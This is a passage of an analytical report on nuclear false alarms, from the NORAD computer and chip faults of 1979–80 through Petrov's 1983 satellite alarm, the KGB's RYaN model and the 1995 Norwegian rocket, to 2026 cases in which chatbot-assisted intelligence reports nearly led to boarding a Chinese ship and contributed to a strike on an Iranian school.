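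The missiles detected in March 1980 were real, but the Soviet Union had launched them for training. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that computers had calculated a possible impact area for one of them that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference lasted five minutes and ended when officers established that the missiles would land on the Soviet Union's Kamchatka peninsula. By then the bomber force had changed its readiness and the president's emergency command aircraft had begun to roll. Odom still thought the conference call had been prudent.

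*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. But Odom's White House memo from that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers handled the alarm without escalating to that level of conference, so the senators' count of four is probably correct.

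### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's underground headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon showed a mass missile attack on the United States. The attack was a simulation written to test the computers, so it looked realistic. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a pattern of missiles aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

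Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Brown wrote that within sixty seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed evidence inconsistent with a real mass attack. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack as spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm.

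As a precaution, NORAD had already launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without the president or the secretary of defense, according to the National Security Archive. Brown assured Carter that the military had not raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Sweeney (2022) writes in the newspaper article *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that the United States prepared its nuclear bombers for launch. That detail may come from June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

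Early press reports blamed a NORAD employee for loading an exercise tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this account a distortion. NORAD was running the simulation on its new 427M computer system, and the output somehow reached the regular warning display. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called Brown's explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

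The underlying weakness was that NORAD tested software on the same system that warned of real attacks. Its officers had asked for a separate test computer, but the request had failed for lack of money. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to GAO.

The Soviet leadership learned of the alarm from American newspapers, if not earlier. Brezhnev told Carter privately that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger" (*Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, 1979). The United States replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". But Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, wrote in a memo that such alarms were not rare and that the "complacency" about them was disturbing (State Department, 1979). He also asked whether Washington would not worry if a false alarm had made the Soviet Union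 scramble a dozen planes.

### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about the 1979 alarm may be about a different night. Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defense, heard it from Brzezinski and published it in 1996. In Gates's account, which the National Security Archive quotes, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles, then called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches.

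UPI (2019) also places the alarm of 9 November at 3 a.m. But Carter wrote on Brown's memo about that alarm that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately". This complaint would be strange if Brzezinski, his own adviser, had known about the alarm at the time, unless Brzezinski also kept it from him afterwards.

Two other alarms fit the hour better. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes the alarm of 3 October 1979, when Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and Odom called the conference that night "eerie". The fault in June 1980 also turned zeros into twos, and the number 2,200 contains only those digits, though this may be a coincidence. Brzezinski could have merged two or three alarms in memory. But the exercise tape in Gates's version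 points to November, so the date remains uncertain.

Accounts of the November alarm also give different numbers of missiles. Brown mentioned more than 200, but was counting only those from submarines. A later headline from the National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400. It also says that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", the opposite of what Brown told Carter. The headline may be missing the word "no", because NORAD officers told Hart in December 1979 that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start.

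### Twos in place of zeros

Hart and Goldwater reconstructed the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. The display soon cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then the display showed land-based missiles coming from the Soviet Union, and a little later a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

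Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference automatically started more precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position, but an officer held it there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown.

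The fault was in a communications multiplexer, the device at NORAD that turned the results of the computer analysis into messages and sent them to the other command posts. NORAD sent messages continuously so that staff would notice if a line failed. These routine messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the missile counts would go.

An integrated circuit in the multiplexer then began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with twos, so a count of 000 could become 002 or 200. The errors appeared in random positions and reached random command posts, where the displays showed each altered count as a warning of that many missiles.

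NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of the messages they were sending. No software compared the finished message with the analysis it was based on. The error was discovered quickly because the satellites and the newest submarine-missile radar also sent their data directly to all four command posts, where officers could look at it as well as NORAD's report.

NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The system was still connected to the nuclear forces, although test data had caused the November alarm seven months earlier. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, the false missiles appeared again at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, and bomber crews restarted their engines.

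Newspapers and engineers both blamed a 46-cent chip, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as a factor. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation mark. The Pentagon also blamed "faulty message design", which matters more for later systems. The chip explains why twos appeared, but the twos looked like missiles only because NORAD's routine test message was an attack warning with zeros for the number of missiles.

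This case is the closest of these to a false summary by a language model, because the evidence was sound and the report of it was wrong. The error was easier to catch than such a summary might be, because the numbers changed at random and differed from one recipient to the next. If every command post had received the same plausible paragraph about a Soviet attack, officers would have needed the direct sensor data to refute it.

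### The repairs

NORAD first made its messages easier to check. It added software that traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, a code calculated from a message's contents that shows whether they changed in transit. A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending, and an alarm sounded whenever a message contained numbers of attacking missiles. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning.

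NORAD also stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. This was probably the best of the repairs, because it did not depend on anyone noticing an error. The new test messages described the state of the line and contained no missile counts for another faulty chip to corrupt.

The command posts also kept open a secure telephone link, called Voice Tell, until a review of the whole system was complete, so that officers could overrule a false computer warning by speaking to each other. After 6 June the military stopped using the 427M computers as its primary source of missile warnings, as Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts*.

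The duty officer at Strategic Air Command previously had to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first. Hart and Goldwater defended the June decision to start the engines as prudent, since bombers have only a few minutes to escape. Checking the warning took some of those minutes, so the new rule reduced false alarms but slightly slowed the response to a real attack.

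The two official investigations disagreed about the management failures behind the alarms. Hart and Goldwater criticised slow purchasing rules that left NORAD with outdated computers, although they did not say that these rules caused the false alarms. GAO found no evidence that purchasing rules had played any part. It blamed procedural errors and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. GAO also reported that eight contractors and four Air Force offices had shared responsibility for building a system of 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. That is close to the kind of complexity that Perrow thought would produce unforeseen accidents.

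In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, arguing that the military could not be left to investigate itself. He also wanted command systems that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond at a chosen time and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Such systems would have made false reports less dangerous, whatever their cause.

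False warnings continued after the repairs. Brown had told Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another, and in 1985 GAO told Congress that the false events "have not stopped".

### How near war was

These records are good evidence of how errors enter a warning system and how staff catch them, but much weaker evidence of how close the alarms came to causing a war. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. GAO wrote that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be right, since a false alarm can frighten another government without bringing anyone close to a launch.

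People stopped every alarm before it reached a missile attack conference, which is the case for reassurance. Brown concluded that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data, but four successes out of four cannot support that claim. Even if each threat assessment conference had a 50 per cent chance of going further, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that none of the four would. Brown's confidence must therefore have come from the safeguards themselves, and the people who ran them had reasons to judge them favourably.

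The National Security Archive summarises two objections to this confidence. Scott Sagan argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Bruce Blair argued that plans to launch under attack weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was real. In 1980, reporters also raised the possibility that Soviet officers might see the American precautions and respond with their own. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were equally good.

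The public record is also incomplete. False warnings during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, some of them involving NORAD, remained almost unknown for many years. Censors have removed large parts of Brown's memos on the 1980 alarms. The record probably leaves out some of the alarms that most embarrassed the military, though the missing cases could be minor.

Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" at the command posts even after officers had decided that the June data were false, and wondered whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Staff had shown that they could dismiss a false report, but they had never had to identify a real one while still looking for the cause of the previous error.

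## Soviet and Russian false warnings: the 1983 satellite alarm and the 1995 Norwegian rocket

The best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, stayed secret until Yuri Votintsev, the former commander of the country's missile defence forces, disclosed it in the early 1990s. Historians have few documents about it and rely mostly on interviews with Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty that night. The public record is almost as sparse for the other famous case, in 1995, when Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile.

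### How the Oko satellites watched for launches

The Soviet Union's satellite warning system was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed how it worked. Each satellite carried an infrared sensor and a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across. Twice a day it climbed to almost 40,000 kilometres above the Earth and dropped back to about 600.

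From the high part of this orbit, the telescope viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle. A rising missile would appear just beyond the edge of the Earth, with its hot exhaust against the cold of space. Soviet engineers chose this view partly because they lacked sensors like those on American satellites, which could pick out a missile against the Earth's surface.

Each satellite was in the right position for only about six hours a day, so a continuous watch needed at least four. The designers planned for nine, mainly so that several could watch the same area at once. If direct sunlight or a reflection from clouds overwhelmed one sensor, another at a different angle might still detect a launch. The designers had therefore foreseen that sunlight could hide a real missile, but in 1983 sunlight caused the system to report a launch that had not happened.

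The alarm came shortly after midnight in Moscow, when it was afternoon in Montana. Sunlight reflected off the tops of high clouds towards a satellite, whose infrared sensor registered bright spots resembling missile exhaust. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) reports that investigators traced the alarm to a single satellite, Cosmos 1382. Podvig's history attributes it to software that handled reflections poorly. The two explanations are compatible, since the sensor recorded real light and the program misclassified it. Programmers later rewrote the software to filter out these reflections.

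Unlike in the American alarm of June 1980, the analysis was wrong and the messages reported it accurately, so NORAD's new checks on outgoing messages would not have caught the error.

Oko was also new and unreliable. The military had put it on combat duty only in 1982, after years of software problems and broken satellites. Only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 had been destroyed this way by the time engineers removed the charges in 1983.

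### What the computer reported

Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and software engineer who spent most of his time improving Oko's programs. He also took regular shifts at Serpukhov-15, the system's control centre, about 70 kilometres from Moscow. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, he was covering for a sick colleague that night and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

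*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes a siren and a wall panel that lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. It then reported four more launches, and the display changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

The console also showed a reliability grade of 3, the highest. Chatham House reports that this grade made Petrov more suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach it in that night's conditions. Few officers could have inferred this, and someone who had never worked on the software would probably have found the top grade convincing.

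The last four reported launches added almost no evidence if the same sunlight had triggered the same sensor each time. Accounts differ on whether readings from other satellites matched the warning. Chatham House writes that Petrov checked them and found that they did, which is hard to reconcile with an investigation that blamed only Cosmos 1382. If they did match, they were weak confirmation, because the satellites shared a design and ground software. The satellites also carried smaller telescopes that gave operators a wide view of the Earth, but bad weather prevented a visual check.

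The warning had probably reached Petrov's superiors before he picked up the telephone. Russia Matters reports that the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, the top military command. Podvig told Korducki that any launch alert was passed up automatically, though Chatham House treats the point as not quite settled. Petrov's task was to tell his superiors whether the warning was credible.

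Sweeney writes that Petrov decided not to notify his superiors, a popular but misleading version of the story. Chatham House and Korducki both say he called his superiors to report a false alarm. If the alerts had gone up the chain of command automatically, his silence would have left the computer's assessment unchallenged.

### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Petrov had been trained to expect an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles. Five missiles, all from one base, could not have destroyed the Soviet forces and would have provoked a devastating reply. This was his best reason for doubting the alarm, because he was comparing the report with what an attacker would plausibly do. It was not conclusive, since a small strike aimed at Soviet leaders or their communications might have begun with a few missiles.

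He also pointed out that no radar had confirmed the launches. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because ground radars would have shown nothing for the first minutes of a real attack, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) adds that the radar network had gaps to the north and north-west. A handful of missiles might have avoided every radar, though a massive attack could not have.

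Petrov also knew that the military had rushed Oko into service. Even so, he later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50. According to Sweeney, he could relax only after about 23 minutes, when the supposed missiles would already have landed.

Votintsev praised Petrov at first. Investigators then pressed him on why he had not recorded events as they happened, and he received a reprimand for errors in the logbook. Petrov was not surprised that he received no medal. He told an interviewer in 2004 that if the military had decorated him, "someone would have had to take the rap", above all the eminent scientists who had designed the system. When an organisation treats false alarms as an embarrassment, its officers have a reason not to report them.

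### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Newspapers called Petrov "the man who saved the world". That description is accurate only if Soviet leaders would have launched their missiles had he confirmed the warning or said nothing. Russia Matters calls a counter-strike the "natural response" to such an alarm.

Podvig disagrees and told Korducki, "Nobody would've pressed the button." Petrov sat several levels below anyone who could order a launch. Officers at the headquarters of the warning system, in the Air Defence Forces and on the General Staff would all have examined the alarm before the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had to make a decision. False alarms were fairly common, and these officers had procedures for checking them.

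According to Podvig, if everyone who received the 1983 alarm had believed it, the Soviet leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which allowed the communications system to carry a launch order but did not launch anything. The leadership would have given the launch order only after evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

Podvig argues more broadly that the Soviet Union never made launch on warning its main plan. Oko could detect missiles from American silos but not from submarines, and the radar network was incomplete. Soviet planners accepted these gaps because they expected enough weapons to survive a small attack. They also expected any nuclear war to follow a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days, in which they could raise the readiness of their forces.

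Many Western analysts concluded from the Soviet Union's weapons that it planned to fire early. It had put much of its effort into land-based missiles with several warheads each, which were vulnerable in their silos and seemed useful only to a state with such a plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* states that the Soviet command system was built for launch on warning. Chatham House accepts that the Soviet Union probably did not have such a policy, but writes that the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear retaliation. Both of Chatham House's claims can be true only if frightened leaders would have abandoned their own plans.

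Three weeks before the 1983 satellite alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet leaders who expected a period of tensions before a war could have believed that such a period had already begun. But there is little sign that the alarm reached them while it was still unresolved. Chatham House reports a general understanding that nobody discussed the alarm's details with senior officials at the time, although some accounts differ.

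Petrov's call probably spared Soviet commanders some dangerous minutes of uncertainty and may have averted a preliminary command, but it probably did not prevent a launch. Even so, Podvig thinks the call took courage, because Petrov was contradicting a computerised system that the military was proud of.

### RYaN and the computed fear of attack

Soviet leaders would have been more likely to believe a false report if they already thought an attack was likely. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had a programme for estimating that likelihood. It was called RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, and some documents add a V for "surprise".

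Andropov started RYaN in 1981, when he was still head of the KGB. Officers abroad looked for political, economic and military signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a first strike. The CIA study *A Cold War Conundrum* traces the programme partly to memories of Hitler's surprise invasion in 1941 and notes that the KGB relied heavily on East German intelligence.

RYaN also had a computer model. The main public source on it is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in part in 2015. According to the review, a special KGB unit ran the program. It was supposed to measure the balance of strength between the two sides objectively, and to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union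 had a computer program* quotes the review's description of a database with "over 40,000 weighted elements" and its judgement that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare.

Such a program would warn leaders that waiting had become dangerous, but it would not detect missiles. A mistaken warning of this kind is in some ways worse than a false missile alarm, because radar cannot disprove it half an hour later.

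People chose the elements in the database and decided how much each should count, so its size did not make the result objective. Random errors in 40,000 entries would largely cancel out, but a bias shared by everyone who chose the weights would not. The incoming reports were also biased, because an officer ordered to find signs of an attack gains little by reporting that there are none. Chatham House describes RYaN reports as often inflated and inaccurate, and Moscow responded to them by asking for more.

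The war scare peaked in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising American readiness in response. The Board thought this advice was right but that the officers involved had acted on "instinct, not informed guidance".

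American analysts disagreed about whether the Soviet fear was real. In December 1983 a CIA analysis, which the National Security Archive summarises, held that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 also dismissed the alarm as propaganda. But the Board, which reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, concluded that Soviet leaders had thought an American first strike increasingly likely. It also concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger".

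Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects much of this using archives from the former Soviet bloc. Miles finds that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and remained a young research project for years afterwards. Miles also quotes Andropov telling the head of East Germany's secret police in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

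The Board had secret intelligence, including reports from the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, but it saw the Soviet leadership only from outside. It recommended interviewing Soviet officials about the scare, a sign of how much it still did not know. Miles could read what Soviet and allied officials had told each other in private. His evidence about the computer model seems stronger, because a program that was not yet working is unlikely to have frightened anyone with its results.

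The Board reports that American intelligence knew by 1984 that KGB and Czechoslovak officers abroad had orders to look for war preparations. Even an unfinished model can influence people if someone draws up a list of alarming signs and sends hundreds of officers to look for them. But to show that a computed score shaped Soviet decisions in 1983, historians would need the score itself and evidence that Andropov or his advisers took it seriously.

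The Board's advice to its own side has held up better than its account of the model. It told analysts to set out each plausible explanation of the evidence and rate both how likely it was and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. Suppose Soviet alarm is 80 per cent likely to be propaganda and 20 per cent likely to be real. If ignoring real fear would do ten times as much harm as ignoring propaganda, the less likely explanation deserves more of the planners' attention, which a single score or a single confident paragraph would not show.

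### The rocket from Andøya

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway's foreign ministry had written to neighbouring countries about it on 21 December. The letter gave the launch site, the areas where parts of the rocket would fall and a launch window of 15 January to 10 February, but no exact time, because the launch depended on the weather.

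Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* reports that Russia was among dozens of countries notified of the launch, but that the notice never reached the radar technicians. Chatham House records two explanations. Russia's foreign ministry may have failed to pass the letter to the military, or, according to the American senator Pat Roberts, the letter "got lost in the mail". An existing agreement on missile launch notifications did not cover the flight because it applied only to American and Soviet ballistic missiles.

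The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than those Norway had used before, and one of its stages came from a retired American tactical missile. The radar at Olenegorsk, in the Russian Arctic, detected it, and on the operators' screens it resembled a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines. The radar had worked properly and the object was real, so another sensor would only have confirmed that something was flying. The operators needed the letter in which Norway had announced the launch.

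Russian officers had reason to worry about even one missile, although five had seemed too few to Petrov. They had studied an attack that would start with a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Its electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics, would stop the radars from working before the main attack arrived. A lone missile from the Norwegian Sea fitted that scenario well.

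The Federation of American Scientists gives the most alarming version of what followed. The radar crew reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A duty general received the report on a special terminal and sent it to the highest level. The command network then set off alerts on the three briefcases, called Chegets, that connected President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The three men conferred while following the rocket on their terminals, and the nuclear forces received a signal to raise their readiness. After about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a response, officers realised the rocket was not a threat.

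Much of this is disputed, and Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) compares Western and Russian accounts. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agreed that the alert reached Yeltsin's briefcase but had heard that it never reached the launch crews. Officers at the radar station told the newspaper Izvestia that they had quickly seen that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, well away from Russia.

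Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. In 2020 he thought it had probably stopped at the command centre of the warning forces, and he found it plausible that officials had staged the scene with the briefcase a day later. Earlier, in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, written for the tenth anniversary, he had said that the alarm seemed to have gone "all the way up the chain of command". He also noted there that Russia had never officially disclosed the details.

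The best evidence that Yeltsin used the briefcase is his own statement. The day after the launch, he announced that he had used it for the first time, had contacted his defence minister and generals, and had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end". He did not say that he had considered firing anything. He also had reasons to emphasise the incident. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and the newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power. The forces that ran the warning system also had a motive to emphasise it, since the Strategic Missile Forces were trying to take over parts of the system.

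Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the 1995 rocket incident the "single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger at all. Pavel Podvig rated the danger three out of ten and said that the Russian system was not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile.

The satellite coverage supports the calmer view. The Nuclear Museum notes that the satellites still monitored the American missile fields around the clock, and Podvig's reconstruction of their orbits for that day shows the coverage. They could not detect launches from the sea, so they could not have identified the rocket, but they could show that no mass attack from American silos was following it. The claim that Russia was two minutes from a deadline also assumes that it was ready to launch on warning, which Podvig disputes.

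### The two alarms compared

| | September 1983 | January 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with the United States | Very hostile | Fairly friendly |
| What the sensor detected | Sunlight on clouds | A real rocket |
| What it seemed to be | Five missiles from silos | One missile from a submarine |
| What could correct the error | Radar, some minutes later | The rocket's path, or Norway's letter |
| Time available or used | About 10 minutes for Petrov | About 8 minutes, in the Federation of American Scientists' account |
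| How high the alarm went | Probably the General Staff | Disputed: the warning forces' command centre or Yeltsin |

The 1995 alarm may have reached a higher level of command than the 1983 one, although relations with the West were far better. This makes it harder to argue that political tension determines how far a false alarm goes. A research rocket may be harder to dismiss than a reflection because it is a real object in flight. Good relations may still have helped once the alarm reached senior officers, who had little reason to expect an attack that January. By the same reasoning, the rocket would have been more dangerous in the autumn of 1983.

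More time improved the evidence in both cases. In 1983, radar data could have contradicted the satellite warning within minutes, and in 1995, each further minute of tracking made it clearer where the rocket was going.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often such alarms happen or how often people recognize them as false. These two became famous because they were dramatic and someone eventually talked about them. If Podvig is right that false alarms were fairly common, most of them are missing from the public record.

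The two cases also cannot show that human judgement is a dependable safeguard. Both warnings were false, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have been right both times. Petrov was right once, when he thought the odds of a real attack were 50-50. He believed that any of his colleagues would have reported an attack, but there is no way to test this.

Podvig's reassurance about 1983 may also be going out of date. He argued that Soviet leaders would not have launched on a warning alone, partly because their warning system was never good enough. In 2003 he saw virtually no chance that Russia's system would ever recover, but Russia has since built new satellites. The reference page *Early warning* lists four that may have been working in January 2026. Four are enough in principle to watch every likely launch area continuously, though reliable detection would probably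 take ten. The satellites send their data to a centre in the east and to Serpukhov-15, where Petrov worked. A more complete system should make fewer mistakes, but leaders may also be more willing to act on its reports.

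## AI-written reports in military and intelligence work

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen, who broke the story for CNN on 18 September, write that aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report. The officials found that an analyst had written it with AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. No other AI-written report is known to have come as close to causing an armed clash between nuclear powers.

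### From a manifest to a boarding party

The analyst started with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (mainly intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

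The chatbot supplied the false statement, but the report's formatting may have done as much harm. Officers trust a standard report partly because a trained person has usually sorted through the evidence to write it. Software can produce the same layout and tone in seconds, so the format no longer shows that anyone did that work. Officials discovered the use of AI only when they investigated, which suggests that the report did not mention it. Shanahan had warned in 2025 that a model's text might enter an ordinary assessment unlabeled.

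It would help to know what the manifest and the intercepts each showed before the chatbot combined them. If the manifest contained an ambiguous name for a chemical or a machine part, a hurried person might have made the same mistake. If nothing in either pointed to nuclear weapons, the chatbot invented the link, and an analyst reading the originals would probably have caught the error. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", which fits either explanation.

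It is also unclear why officials looked again. If they routinely check before any boarding, that safeguard works, though it comes late. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

Someone probably had time to ask the analyst for the original intelligence. Lillis and Cohen do not give the interval between the report and the planned boarding, but it was long enough for the military to draw up a plan and launch aircraft. In June 1980, officers had only minutes, but they could compare NORAD's false message with data straight from the sensors.

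### How solid the story is

CNN's account depends on four unnamed sources. Two described troops preparing to board, and one of those two and a third described the aircraft. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a summary by the news agency AFP, adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. The summary repeats CNN's reporting, so it does not independently confirm the incident.

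CNN could not learn what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The chatbot apparently had access to secret intercepts, so it probably ran on a government network. A private company may still have made the underlying model, because a former official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. But President Donald Trump had by then ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and given the Pentagon six months to phase them out, so the analyst could have used Claude or another model.

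One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted, and an earlier case suggests some caution. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors opened its containers in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China protested angrily, but nobody fired a shot. A boarding in 2026 would have been more dangerous, because armed troops would have carried it out during a war. Even then, leaders in Washington and Beijing would have had several chances to stop before their countries fought each other.

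### Requests for an investigation

Within days of CNN's story, three Democratic senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking for an investigation. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes the letter from Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the committees for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending. The senators wanted inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to examine the ship report and a missile strike on an Iranian school. They also asked whether AI had contributed to other serious, undisclosed targeting failures.

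The senators' letter adds no evidence to CNN's account of the ship incident. They relied on "a public report" and wrote of "potential AI-hallucination". They may know more than they wrote, because committee leaders can see classified material.

The senators also wrote in the letter that no intelligence product sent to readers should contain errors generated by AI, particularly if it might lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary. No intelligence office could meet this standard, since analysts have never kept all their own errors out of their reports. The part about attacks is more practical, because an office could check a report more thoroughly when it might lead someone to use force.

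No inspector general appeared to have published findings by early December 2026. In a further request on 29 October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House for a closed briefing by 11 November on its use of chatbots, including any past incidents that had raised concerns (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They wrote that the ship incident "could have easily precipitated a war with China".

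Raskin and Garcia mainly asked about the president's own use of AI. They cited press reports that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Trump reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. If the reports are accurate, the president got an answer to an intelligence question directly from a chatbot, without an analyst who might have corrected it. The officials who stopped the boarding, by contrast, could trace the report to its author.

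The Pentagon office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts the death toll above 150. The headline goes further than the article's evidence. Erfan summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials described an unreleased Pentagon review. The review listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as causes, along with too much reliance on AI.

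The old data are the best-supported part of the explanation. Months before Bloomberg's investigation, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had built its target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Air Force Times. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, reports that American intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

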